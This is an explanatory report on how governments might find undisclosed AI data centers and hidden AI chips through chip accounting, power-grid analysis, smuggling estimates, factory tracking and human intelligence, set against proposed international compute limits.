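# Detecting Undisclosed AI Data Centers with Human Intelligence, Power-Grid Analysis and Cyber Operations

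## What counts as an undisclosed AI data center and why a state would look for one

An undisclosed AI data center is a site that runs AI chips and that its owner has not declared to those who have a right to know about it, or who want to. A data center is a building, or part of one, that mainly houses computer systems. AI chips are processors specialized for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Developing the most capable models takes thousands of these chips working together. The chips take up space, draw electricity and give off heat, so they are easier to track than software or ideas, and most plans for limiting AI development start from knowing where the chips are.

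Whether a data center is "undisclosed" depends on what others know about it, not on whether it is legal. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, use a related term, "unauthorized data centers", for facilities that exceed an agreed limit on computing capacity or networking. A state could build an unauthorized data center openly. A company or an army can also lawfully run an undisclosed one if no rule requires it to report anything, and most undisclosed sites today are presumably lawful for this reason.

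### Secret sites, hidden chips and scattered clusters

An owner can hide computing power by building or converting a site without disclosing it. Less obviously, the owner can declare a data center but understate what it contains, for instance by placing AI chips among ordinary servers. The owner can also spread the chips over many networked sites, each too small to attract attention.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) worry that a state could hide AI development through distributed training, in which separate data centers share the work of training one model. Their survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centers. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a state divides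 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. Even if this made training 30% more expensive, a government set on cheating could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 US homes, and they doubt that a load of that size would reveal the site.

Chips hidden inside a declared site pose a different problem because the site's location is already known. Inspectors can count the chips, check their identifiers and install cameras. They can also compare the site's actual power use with what the declared chips should draw, although this is harder where old and new chips, or AI and non-AI chips, share a building. Spies and hackers help most when inspectors don't know where to go, so what follows is mainly about secret sites, with scattered clusters as the hardest case.

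### Chips, H100-equivalents and megawatts

Scher and Thiergart take their definition of an AI chip from US export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centers. The definition excludes most gaming graphics cards and ordinary processors. This boundary is somewhat unstable. US officials have already had to revise it, and if someone learned to pool gaming cards for large training runs, a lot of consumer hardware would become relevant.

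AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, roughly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one elementary step of arithmetic. Analysts measure the total work in a training run in FLOP and the speed of a set of chips in FLOP/s.

Running 100,000 H100s takes about 130 megawatts (MW) of electricity. Scher and Thiergart derive this from Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX H100, a server with eight of the chips and a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts (kW). That is 1.275 kW per chip, or 127.5 MW for 100,000 chips. The figure covers everything in the server, including its ordinary processors, memory and fans, but not the building's cooling plant.

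Many calculations use 1 kW per chip instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 MW, and Scher and Thiergart themselves treat 1 MW as about 1,000 H100s when they discuss which data centers should register. Rounding makes it easy to convert between chips and megawatts. It understates the load by a little over a fifth, but that hardly matters when judging whether a site is nearer 1 MW or 10 MW.

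Misjudging the age of the chips causes a larger error. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, chips two years newer than the H100 would need about 50 MW to match 100,000 H100s. An analyst who finds an unexplained 50 MW load and applies the H100 conversion would underestimate the site's computing power by more than half.

### Three reasons to search

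The literature on hidden data centers is mostly about verifying an agreement. A common objection to any treaty that limits AI is that countries would sign it and then run covert projects. MIRI replies that monitoring chip supply chains and data centers, backed by satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers, would make large covert projects hard to hide. This depends on someone being able to find what a country leaves out of its declaration. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They add that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a hidden stock would still matter after new production had made it a small share of the world total.

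How long a state must keep searching depends on whether the agreement also controls new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, the search only has to cover chips that existed when the agreement began. If some new chips escape monitoring, the search would have to continue indefinitely. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities "likely don't exist today", but warned that governments could start building them as they recognize the stakes.

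Export controls give a state reason to search even without a treaty. US rules bar the sale of the most powerful AI chips to many countries, so the operators of a data center full of smuggled chips have a motive to hide it. Investigators usually start with the chips and try to trace them to the building. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs records for a surge of imports into a region beyond what its declared facilities need. They also suggest Blue Lantern, a US State Department program that checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery, as a model for AI hardware. Scher and Thiergart wanted the US government to track resales of H100s closely throughout 2025. The data center may be legal where it stands, and if the host government welcomes it, outside investigators can expect little help.

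A government may also simply want to know how strong a rival is. To judge this, it needs to estimate the rival's total computing power, declared or not, and how the rival is using it. Some of this work is evidently under way. On 8 December 2026, Warren P. Strobel reported in The Washington Post that the CIA was sharing some top-secret intelligence and analysis with leading US AI companies, citing one current and two former US officials. According to the summary in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026), a new CIA unit briefs the companies on China's AI strategy, where Chinese work is advancing or struggling, and which US technologies Chinese intelligence agencies are targeting. Two of the officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI business as recipients. The Post could not confirm which firms take part or how detailed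 the material is.

Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes Strobel's article as saying that the briefings appear to break with a long-standing policy against giving US companies foreign trade secrets collected by spy agencies. On 9 December the Chinese foreign ministry said it was "gravely concerned" and accused US agencies of stealing trade secrets. If the report is right, the CIA collects enough on Chinese AI to fill regular briefings. The topics that Stan lists do not include the location of data centers, so the report is weak evidence that anyone is looking for hidden ones.

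### Limits in the proposed agreements

No international agreement limiting AI computing power was in force in early December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposal did not yet exist. In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the text still presented it as an example of what such an agreement could look like. There is therefore no settled minimum size of site that a search would have to find, and the proposals differ widely on it.

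Scher and colleagues propose the strictest limit, which would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. That is two of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten compare this limit with those in three other plans: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre; and a proposal for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, which caps training runs but not cluster speed. The table converts the speed limits assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 1.3 kW per H100.

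| Proposal | Monitoring or license required above | Prohibited above | Largest permitted training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s (about 20 kW) | no separate limit | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 100 H100s (130 kW) | 10,000 H100s (13 MW) | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 1,000 H100s (1.3 MW) | 100,000 H100s (130 MW) | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | none | 10²⁵ FLOP |

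Sixteen H100s running at their full theoretical speed would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the point at which Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run, and about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP that they would prohibit. At the same speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which Aguirre would leave unlicensed, could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks. Real chips run well below full speed, so the actual times are longer.

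Scher and colleagues choose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed. They cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a limit that is adequate when governments sign a treaty would be nine times too high two years later, unless they also restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose. A low limit makes the search much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit comes down. Methods that look for large buildings or large electrical loads cannot find a pair of servers in an office. Scher and Thiergart, who were surveying methods rather than proposing a treaty, left open whether monitoring should begin at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents.

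### Human sources, grid data and cyber operations

Scher and Thiergart write that national intelligence operations could find undisclosed data centers, "including via human intelligence, power grid analysis, and cyber operations". Human intelligence is information from people, including recruited agents, defectors, whistleblowers, careless talkers and employees who answer an inspector's questions. Power-grid analysis means examining electricity supply, including generators that are not connected to the grid, for consumption that no known customer explains. A cyber operation here is covert access to computer systems to collect information. Scher and Thiergart group it with the interception of communications and would direct both at AI developers, data centers and chip producers.

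In practice the methods overlap. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could obtain grid data through espionage, so a power analyst's data may well have come from an engineer at the utility or from a hacked server. If so, the power analysis and the human or cyber source behind it count as one piece of evidence.

In the appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of each method. They rate human intelligence and cyber operations "High", meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle. They rate power-grid analysis "Medium", meaning that it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. They expect a state could put any of the three in place in less than a year.

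These ratings assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of them. The ratings also measure how ready a method is, not how often it works. Recruiting informants is rated "High" because states have long known how to do it, but the rating doesn't give the probability of finding an informant at a particular hidden site.

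The same list includes visual and infrared satellite images, the detection of underground construction, financial intelligence and the tracking of specialists. Satellites need no access to the other country, but their images are unlikely to show whether a data center is used for AI. A source inside the building or the operator's network could settle that. Of the eight other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include monitoring of power consumption and four include human intelligence or interviews. Only two mention cyber or signals intelligence, perhaps because few people drafting an agreement want to include hacking in it.

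Scher and Thiergart think the search for secret data centers is "unlikely to be the load-bearing part of a verification regime", because a capable state could hide AI chips among other computers or build data centers in secret, although whistleblowers might still expose it. They think detection may work if the sites of concern hold more than about 50,000 chips. If smaller sites are also a concern, they would rather track chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones. Intelligence services would then look for any chips missing from the count.

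## Estimating how many AI chips could be hidden

An intelligence service can estimate how many AI chips could be hidden by taking the rough number made worldwide and subtracting those that have failed and those it can place in known facilities. The remainder is the most that anyone could be hiding. If 50,000 H100-equivalents are unaccounted for and an informant describes a secret cluster of 100,000, either the informant or the count is wrong. If 2 million are unaccounted for, the informant could be right. Analysts can also use the remainder to set a starting probability that a hidden site of a given size exists, before they have heard from any source or looked at any electricity data.

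The remainder is hard to estimate because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Public estimates put the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Overestimating that stock by 5% would add a million nonexistent H100-equivalents to the remainder. To rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 by counting alone, an analyst would have to know the stock to within about 0.5%.

### Twenty million chips and their owners

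The most complete public count of AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI chips and large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten use it to estimate how many chips could be in hidden facilities. They describe Epoch's total as a number of chips, but it appears to be in H100-equivalents, since it roughly matches Epoch's other figures in that unit.

| Ownership | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
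|---|---|---|
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China, company not identified | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 million | 17% |
| All | 20.2 million | |

The third row combines chips held by smaller companies whose names are known with chips whose owners nobody has identified. Together they would be enough for 33 clusters of 100,000 H100s, drawing about 4,300 MW in total, but Koopmanschap and Barten say only that "hundreds of thousands to millions" of chips have no known owner. A private firm with 2,000 chips usually has no reason to tell the public about them, but its supplier, bank and tax office may all know, and an intelligence service or a treaty inspectorate could ask them.

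The same caution applies to locations. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the world's stock of AI chips, or 3 million H100-equivalents. It looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images. Companies that Epoch AI could name own at least 12.7 million of the H100-equivalents it did not locate. Most of those chips are presumably in ordinary commercial data centers that nobody has tried to map publicly.

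A chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown building, especially if the owner takes orders from a government that wants it hidden. The public count therefore limits the hidden stock only to the roughly 17 million H100-equivalents without a public location. That limit is too high to be useful until investigators can confirm what is in the buildings, which requires inspections or secret sources.

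### What smuggling into China shows

Chip smuggling is the best-documented case of owners trying to hide chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% interval) into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

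Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, first from the chips that leave legitimate supply chains and then from those that reach users in China. For the first estimate, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations during 2024 and 2025. They come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000, most of them recent models, amount to some 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap doesn't show where they went, and Epoch AI's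 model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

Epoch AI then adjusts the total down for false or overstated allegations and up for undetected smuggling. The upward adjustment matters much more. Suppose, as a round number, that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents actually reached China. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators detect about a quarter of diversion, which would make the true total 600,000. If they detect 10%, the true total is 1.5 million, and if they detect 80%, it is less than 190,000. This crude calculation comes close to Epoch AI's full simulation, which gives a median of about 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

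So nearly all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, for which there is little direct evidence. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on tax evasion, for which it uses a detection rate of 25%, and corporate fraud, for which it uses 33%. It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trades because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. Its report gives the upper limit for the rate as 80% in the text but 60% in a note.

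For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China (an estimated 38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. The median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Outsiders can attempt such a count because selling these chips is legal inside China and the dealers want customers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips in a non-exhaustive search of three Chinese online marketplaces.

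The overlap between the two estimates is somewhat reassuring, but their agreement with other published figures is less so. CNAS researchers had earlier estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, built on that estimate to reach a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI modeled its dealer estimate on the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

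The ownership count probably includes the smuggled chips somewhere other than the China row of the table. Epoch AI describes the chips in its alleged smuggling cases as equal to about a quarter of those China had bought legally or made itself. That implies legal holdings of a little over 1.1 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the amount in the China row. If the smuggled chips are all under "other owners", they make up about a fifth of that row at Epoch AI's median and nearly half at its upper limit. Some may instead be listed under the company that first bought them.

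The known buyers of these chips include ordinary businesses. One vendor told The New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. If China signed a treaty and meant to keep it, it could require these firms to declare what they have, so most of these chips are not "hidden" in the sense that matters for an agreement. Epoch AI's detection rate comes from commercial crime and is probably too high for a secret state project, which would have no need to advertise and could punish employees who talked to reporters.

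The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad, which US rules generally permit. Counting the chips inside a country therefore doesn't show how much computing power it can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using computing power without information about cloud companies' operations, and recommends requiring those companies to identify their customers. It also expresses hope that the government already has a credible secret estimate.

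### How much a government could set aside before a deal

A government that planned to cheat on a future agreement could start hiding chips before anyone began counting them. The most detailed estimate of how many it could hide is in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario's "Plan A", the United States and China put their AI chips in data centers that both can audit, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

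The scenario's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. On those assumptions, it estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate of the hidden stock was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents when the group released the scenario.

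That median estimates how much computing power a covert project might have when it starts, with no allowance for the chance of later detection. The group thinks other countries would very likely discover a project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, though it is less sure of this than of its other conclusions. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000, which is 0.25% of a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. A project with 1.5 million would have 0.75%.

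Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centers too big to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC would lead to the others. The remaining 1.5% is just above the top of the supplement's interval, so it is better read as a pessimistic case than as a best guess.

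The estimate that a state could hide at most 1.4% of the world's computing power is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers have already moved about 3% of it into China. The stock is growing quickly, so the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 would be only 0.3% of 200 million. Smuggled chips also belong to many different owners, and a government would have to collect them without leaving evidence. The estimates are compatible only if the governments start with good records and growth continues. If they froze production at the 2025 level instead, Epoch AI's median would stay at about 3%.

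The plan is meant to allow verification without trust, but the newsletter writer Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of how much computing power it has. Friedman also points out that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet, by the project's own assessment, but the scenario goes from immature prototypes to accounting for about 99% of the world's AI computing power in roughly three years.

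The objection is much stronger for chips that Chinese companies design and manufacture at home than for chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made. The sellers' records for the Nvidia chips are outside China, so the United States could check a Chinese declaration against them. The sales records for the Chinese chips are in China, so US analysts would have to accept them, steal them or estimate production from other evidence.

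People also disagree about how much a hidden stock of this size would matter. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a covert effort with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Some critics think this is complacent. A common estimate is that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100, so by that measure 1.5 million H100s is an enormous amount of computing power. The AI Futures Project replies that AI progress depends heavily on computing power and that a covert project would have far less of it than the open ones. New algorithms would leak to the covert project but new chips would not, so the plan lets computing power grow and tries to hold back progress in algorithms.

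Other critics think the project's concern about cheating is excessive. They argue that a government that feared AI enough to sign an agreement might not want to cheat, and that spies would probably catch it if it did. Some add that most AI chips may break within about five years, so a hidden stock would shrink unless its owner could replace them. The reply to the first point is that each side would still gain from having slightly more powerful AI than the other, even if both would prefer that nobody went further. If the five-year figure is about right, chip failure would help the searchers, but it would also complicate their count, because a cheating government could report working chips as broken.

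The value of a hidden stock also depends on how many chips everyone else has. In Plan A, 100,000 secret chips would give their owner little advantage, because the world would also have hundreds of millions of monitored ones. If the agreement had instead shut down or destroyed most of the world's AI chips, the same 100,000 could put their owner in the lead. Strict agreements therefore need a more accurate count than permissive ones.

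### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory because so few plants make them, and Koopmanschap and Barten make the same case in more detail. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

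In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow every new AI chip through fabrication, testing and packaging until someone installed it in a monitored facility. The authorities would refuse transfers to anywhere else by default, and would halt production at any plant where they could not track the output. As a last resort, they could stop all production, because there are so few plants.

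Unlike a search for buildings, tracking chips works about as well for a small limit as for a large one, because an inspector at a packaging plant does the same job in either case. Stealing 16 chips in transit would be easier than stealing 100,000, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no particular size at which tracking stops working. They also consider secret factories for advanced chips infeasible at present. If such factories became feasible, they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers they supplied.

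Tracking would also improve the count. Once every new chip has a record, the number of unaccounted-for chips stops growing and then shrinks as old chips fail.

But by the time tracking began, some 20 million H100-equivalents would already have been sold, or perhaps ten times that by the end of the decade. For these, investigators have only the records that sellers happened to keep, which name the first buyer, and that buyer may be a front. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes how the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon that are packaged into chips) from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. TSMC presumably knew exactly how many dies it had made, but its customer records were wrong about who was getting them. An analyst relying on those records would have had the right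 total but placed a large part of it in the wrong country.

Checking the delivery address is of limited help. One case that Epoch AI lists involved a $120 million order so large that Nvidia's rules required its staff to visit and confirm the installation, yet Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled. Unnamed sources have also alleged that smugglers built data centers abroad to satisfy Nvidia and its partners, then took them apart and reassembled them elsewhere. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, that it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom datacenters" and considered the idea far-fetched. Even if no one has done this, a single visit shows only that the chips were there that day. Keeping a count accurate requires frequent visits or equipment that reports when a chip moves.

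Investigators could not locate missing chips from a count alone, even a perfect one. If the count came up 100,000 H100-equivalents short, the missing chips might be running in one large building or 20 small ones, or they might be stored in a warehouse, drawing no power. The seller's records might also be wrong. The shortfall would justify a search and let investigators estimate roughly how much computing power was missing, but they would need another kind of evidence to find it.

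## Finding out from people: spies, whistleblowers and interviews

Someone who has worked on a hidden data center can tell investigators where it is and perhaps what it is for. But investigators first have to reach such people, who may be loyal, frightened or unaware that there is anything to report. Some of the people who come forward are also lying.

### Who has to know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the kinds of employees who would know about undeclared computing power, including construction crews, guards, and the finance and legal staff who handle the purchases. Scher and colleagues add the technicians who install the cooling. Most of these people would know about only part of the project. The table roughly shows what each group could reveal if the owner kept the groups apart.

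| Group | Could reveal | Might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and cooling technicians | Location, floor area, cooling capacity, completion date | Who will use the site and why |
| Utility engineers | Location, megawatts, date of connection | What the electricity is for |
| Chip suppliers and brokers | Number and type of chips, delivery date | Final location, if the buyer is a front |
| Operators, maintenance staff and guards | Location, rough number of servers, whether they are running | What the servers compute |
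| AI researchers and engineers | Purpose, computing power used, progress | Location, if they work remotely |
| Officials and procurement staff | Purpose, budget, number of sites | Technical details |

An electrician may be more useful for finding a site than a researcher who logs in from another city. Once inspectors or satellite analysts have an address, they can look for other evidence of what is inside.

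The number of people involved depends on the project's size and how its owner runs it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors AI companies credited for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers, and a large site can need thousands of construction workers. A covert project that copied published methods might need fewer researchers.

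Hiding a site can increase the number of people who know about it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. The state might have to hire one of the few companies that have done this before, and the company's staff would be potential sources. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. If the owner splits the chips among 20 sites, more people may know something, but a guard at one site can expose only a twentieth of the project.

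### Recruited agents

A recruited agent is someone with access to secrets whom an intelligence officer has persuaded to pass them on. The officer has to meet such people, win them over and then stay in touch without attracting attention. Baker and colleagues note that such intelligence work may succeed without the other side's cooperation, so it is suitable for checking a state that is actively cheating. A sealed site whose staff rarely travel would still be very hard to penetrate.

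*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists the traditional motives for spying as money, ideology, compromise (blackmail) and ego. Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the research organization RAND, thinks many people working on AI are also uneasy about it. Some would respond to an appeal to help the West beat China. Others would consider that trivial compared with the risk of human extinction, and would want to hear that the United States will develop AI more carefully.

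Officers also have to recognize signs of a data center in what they hear. Mulligan argues that the CIA's system for telling officers what to look for is too slow for AI, and that all officers need basic training in the subject. Without it, an officer looking for terrorists might ignore a contractor's story about fitting industrial chillers in an army warehouse.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests sting operations, in which officers pose as recruiters for a covert project to see which researchers would join or which chip owners would rent to them. Before a real project starts, this could expose people willing to break the rules. Stings seem less useful against a government that assigns its own staff.

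The CIA's losses in China show the risk of relying on agents. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Chinese authorities had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the agency's sources between 2010 and 2012. Some investigators suspected a traitor inside the CIA, while others thought Chinese intelligence had broken into the agency's covert system for communicating with sources. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to pass secrets to China, but the public record does not establish how much of the damage Lee caused. A single failure seems to have exposed many of the sources, so they did not give the CIA independent chances of learning something. William Burns, then the agency's director, said in 2023 that it had made progress in rebuilding.

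Agents can also mislead the service that recruits them. Some invent information because they have lost their access or want more money. Others are double agents controlled by the other side. A state with a hidden data center could use a double agent to send searchers to an unrelated building. A false accusation would then make it harder to persuade anyone the next time. According to Mulligan, most volunteers who approach an embassy are unhelpful or dangerous, but many of the best agents in history began that way, so an intelligence service can't turn them all away.

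### Defectors and exile groups

A defector has left the country, so officers can question them for weeks and compare their answers with other evidence. But their information keeps getting older, and they may exaggerate to win asylum or money. The best-known defector to have invented information is an Iraqi code-named "Curveball".

A different Iraqi defector gave accurate information about a secret nuclear program. Since the early 1980s, Iraq had been working on electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses large magnets to enrich uranium for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites during that time but missed the program. Western governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but were mostly looking for gas centrifuges, partly because the United States had abandoned the electromagnetic method after the Second World War. The program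 stayed secret for about nine years, until an Iraqi engineer reached US forces after the 1991 Gulf War and described it. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying its equipment away from a military base, and Iraq admitted the program in July.

This case happened under unusually favorable conditions. The defector came forward after a war that had left part of Iraq under foreign military protection, and the UN Security Council had given inspectors far greater powers than usual. A country that has not recently lost a war would give its engineers fewer chances to leave, and could refuse to let anyone check their claims.

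Exile groups collect information from contacts still in their home country. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, told reporters in Washington about a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which turned out to be a uranium enrichment plant. It had been under construction for about two years. Many accounts credit the group with the discovery, but Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds it more convincing that US intelligence had already alerted the IAEA. If so, at least one government knew about the site before the group made it public. It is also unclear whether the group found Natanz through its own contacts or learned of it from a government, so analysts who treated the exiles and the intelligence service as separate sources might have counted the same source twice.

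Baker looks at four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations started mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies. Iraq was the exception, because of the postwar inspections. The IAEA's routine procedures did not provide the main lead in any of the four countries. This is good evidence that national intelligence matters for finding secret sites, but not that the intelligence came mostly from human sources, since those agencies also had satellites and intercepted communications. The four cases also include only programs that somebody eventually found.

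### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers are insiders who deliberately report wrongdoing, often while still employed. The most famous nuclear case is Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear center. US spy planes had photographed the site in 1958, and the US government publicly identified it as a reactor in December 1960. By 1974 the CIA believed that Israel had produced nuclear weapons. But American visitors to Dimona in the 1960s never found the underground plant where Israel extracted plutonium. Vanunu photographed the plant and took the pictures to The Sunday Times. The newspaper published the story in October 1986, after the plant had been secret for about 20 years. Experts it consulted estimated that Israel could have made 100 to 200 weapons, many more than most outsiders had thought.

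Vanunu revealed what was underneath a site that was already known and how much it could produce, which an analyst could not have worked out from pictures of the roof. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Rome before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison.

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protection. The main evidence on how such a scheme might work comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which studies a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases, dating from 1978 to 2020. At least 87% appeared to have some moral motive, and at least a third held a grudge. Money was a motive for 27%, although only four people had used a procedure that could have paid them. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation.

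At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it, which is encouraging for an agreement that needs early warning. But in the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years, and in a quarter of them it lasted eight years or more. Half of the whistleblowers first complained inside their own organization. In a secret state project, that would alert the people responsible for hiding it.

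These figures do not show how likely an employee is to speak up. The sample consists of well-known people whose reports succeeded, and at least 73% of the cases were in the United States. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by recording information about colleagues who stayed silent, but they could not include wrongdoing that nobody reported.

They recommend rewards, protection from retaliation and anonymous reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. That model is hard to apply to a government that breaks a treaty, because there may be no fine to share. The other parties to the treaty would have to pay whistleblowers from their own funds and offer them a safe place to live. Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial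 year and made awards to 47 people, and critics say 30 to 50 staff are far too few to sort through them.

Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to appear because governments would sign a strict agreement only if many people were worried about AI. That seems plausible for the general population, but a government that planned to cheat would choose staff who weren't worried, or tell its staff that the other side was cheating too.

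Employees may also have difficulty getting a message out. Encrypted messaging doesn't help if their employer has tampered with their computers or if they work in front of a camera. Baker and colleagues propose that the agreement require relevant employees to regularly visit a building controlled by the inspecting side. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit wouldn't reveal who had talked. Employees could also check the parts of their employer's declaration that they know about, and might notice something missing without realizing that they were exposing a violation.

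The scheme has an obvious gap, because a state would not send inspectors the staff of an undeclared site. Inspectors could compare the list of visitors with publications and social media, and Baker and colleagues point out that an impostor could reveal the deception. But the most useful visitors for finding a secret site might be people only loosely connected to it, such as technicians at a declared data center who had seen a rack of servers leave. Suppliers' staff could also help, but there may be too many to bring in, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each employ around 100,000 people.

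### Interviews by inspectors

Inspectors can also learn from people who don't intend to tell them anything. They might ask several technicians separately where a shipment went and look for contradictions, or ask an engineer to explain a project that exists only on paper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* would extend the interviews to people close to the researchers. All of this works only if the agreement gives inspectors the right to question people and the state lets them use it.

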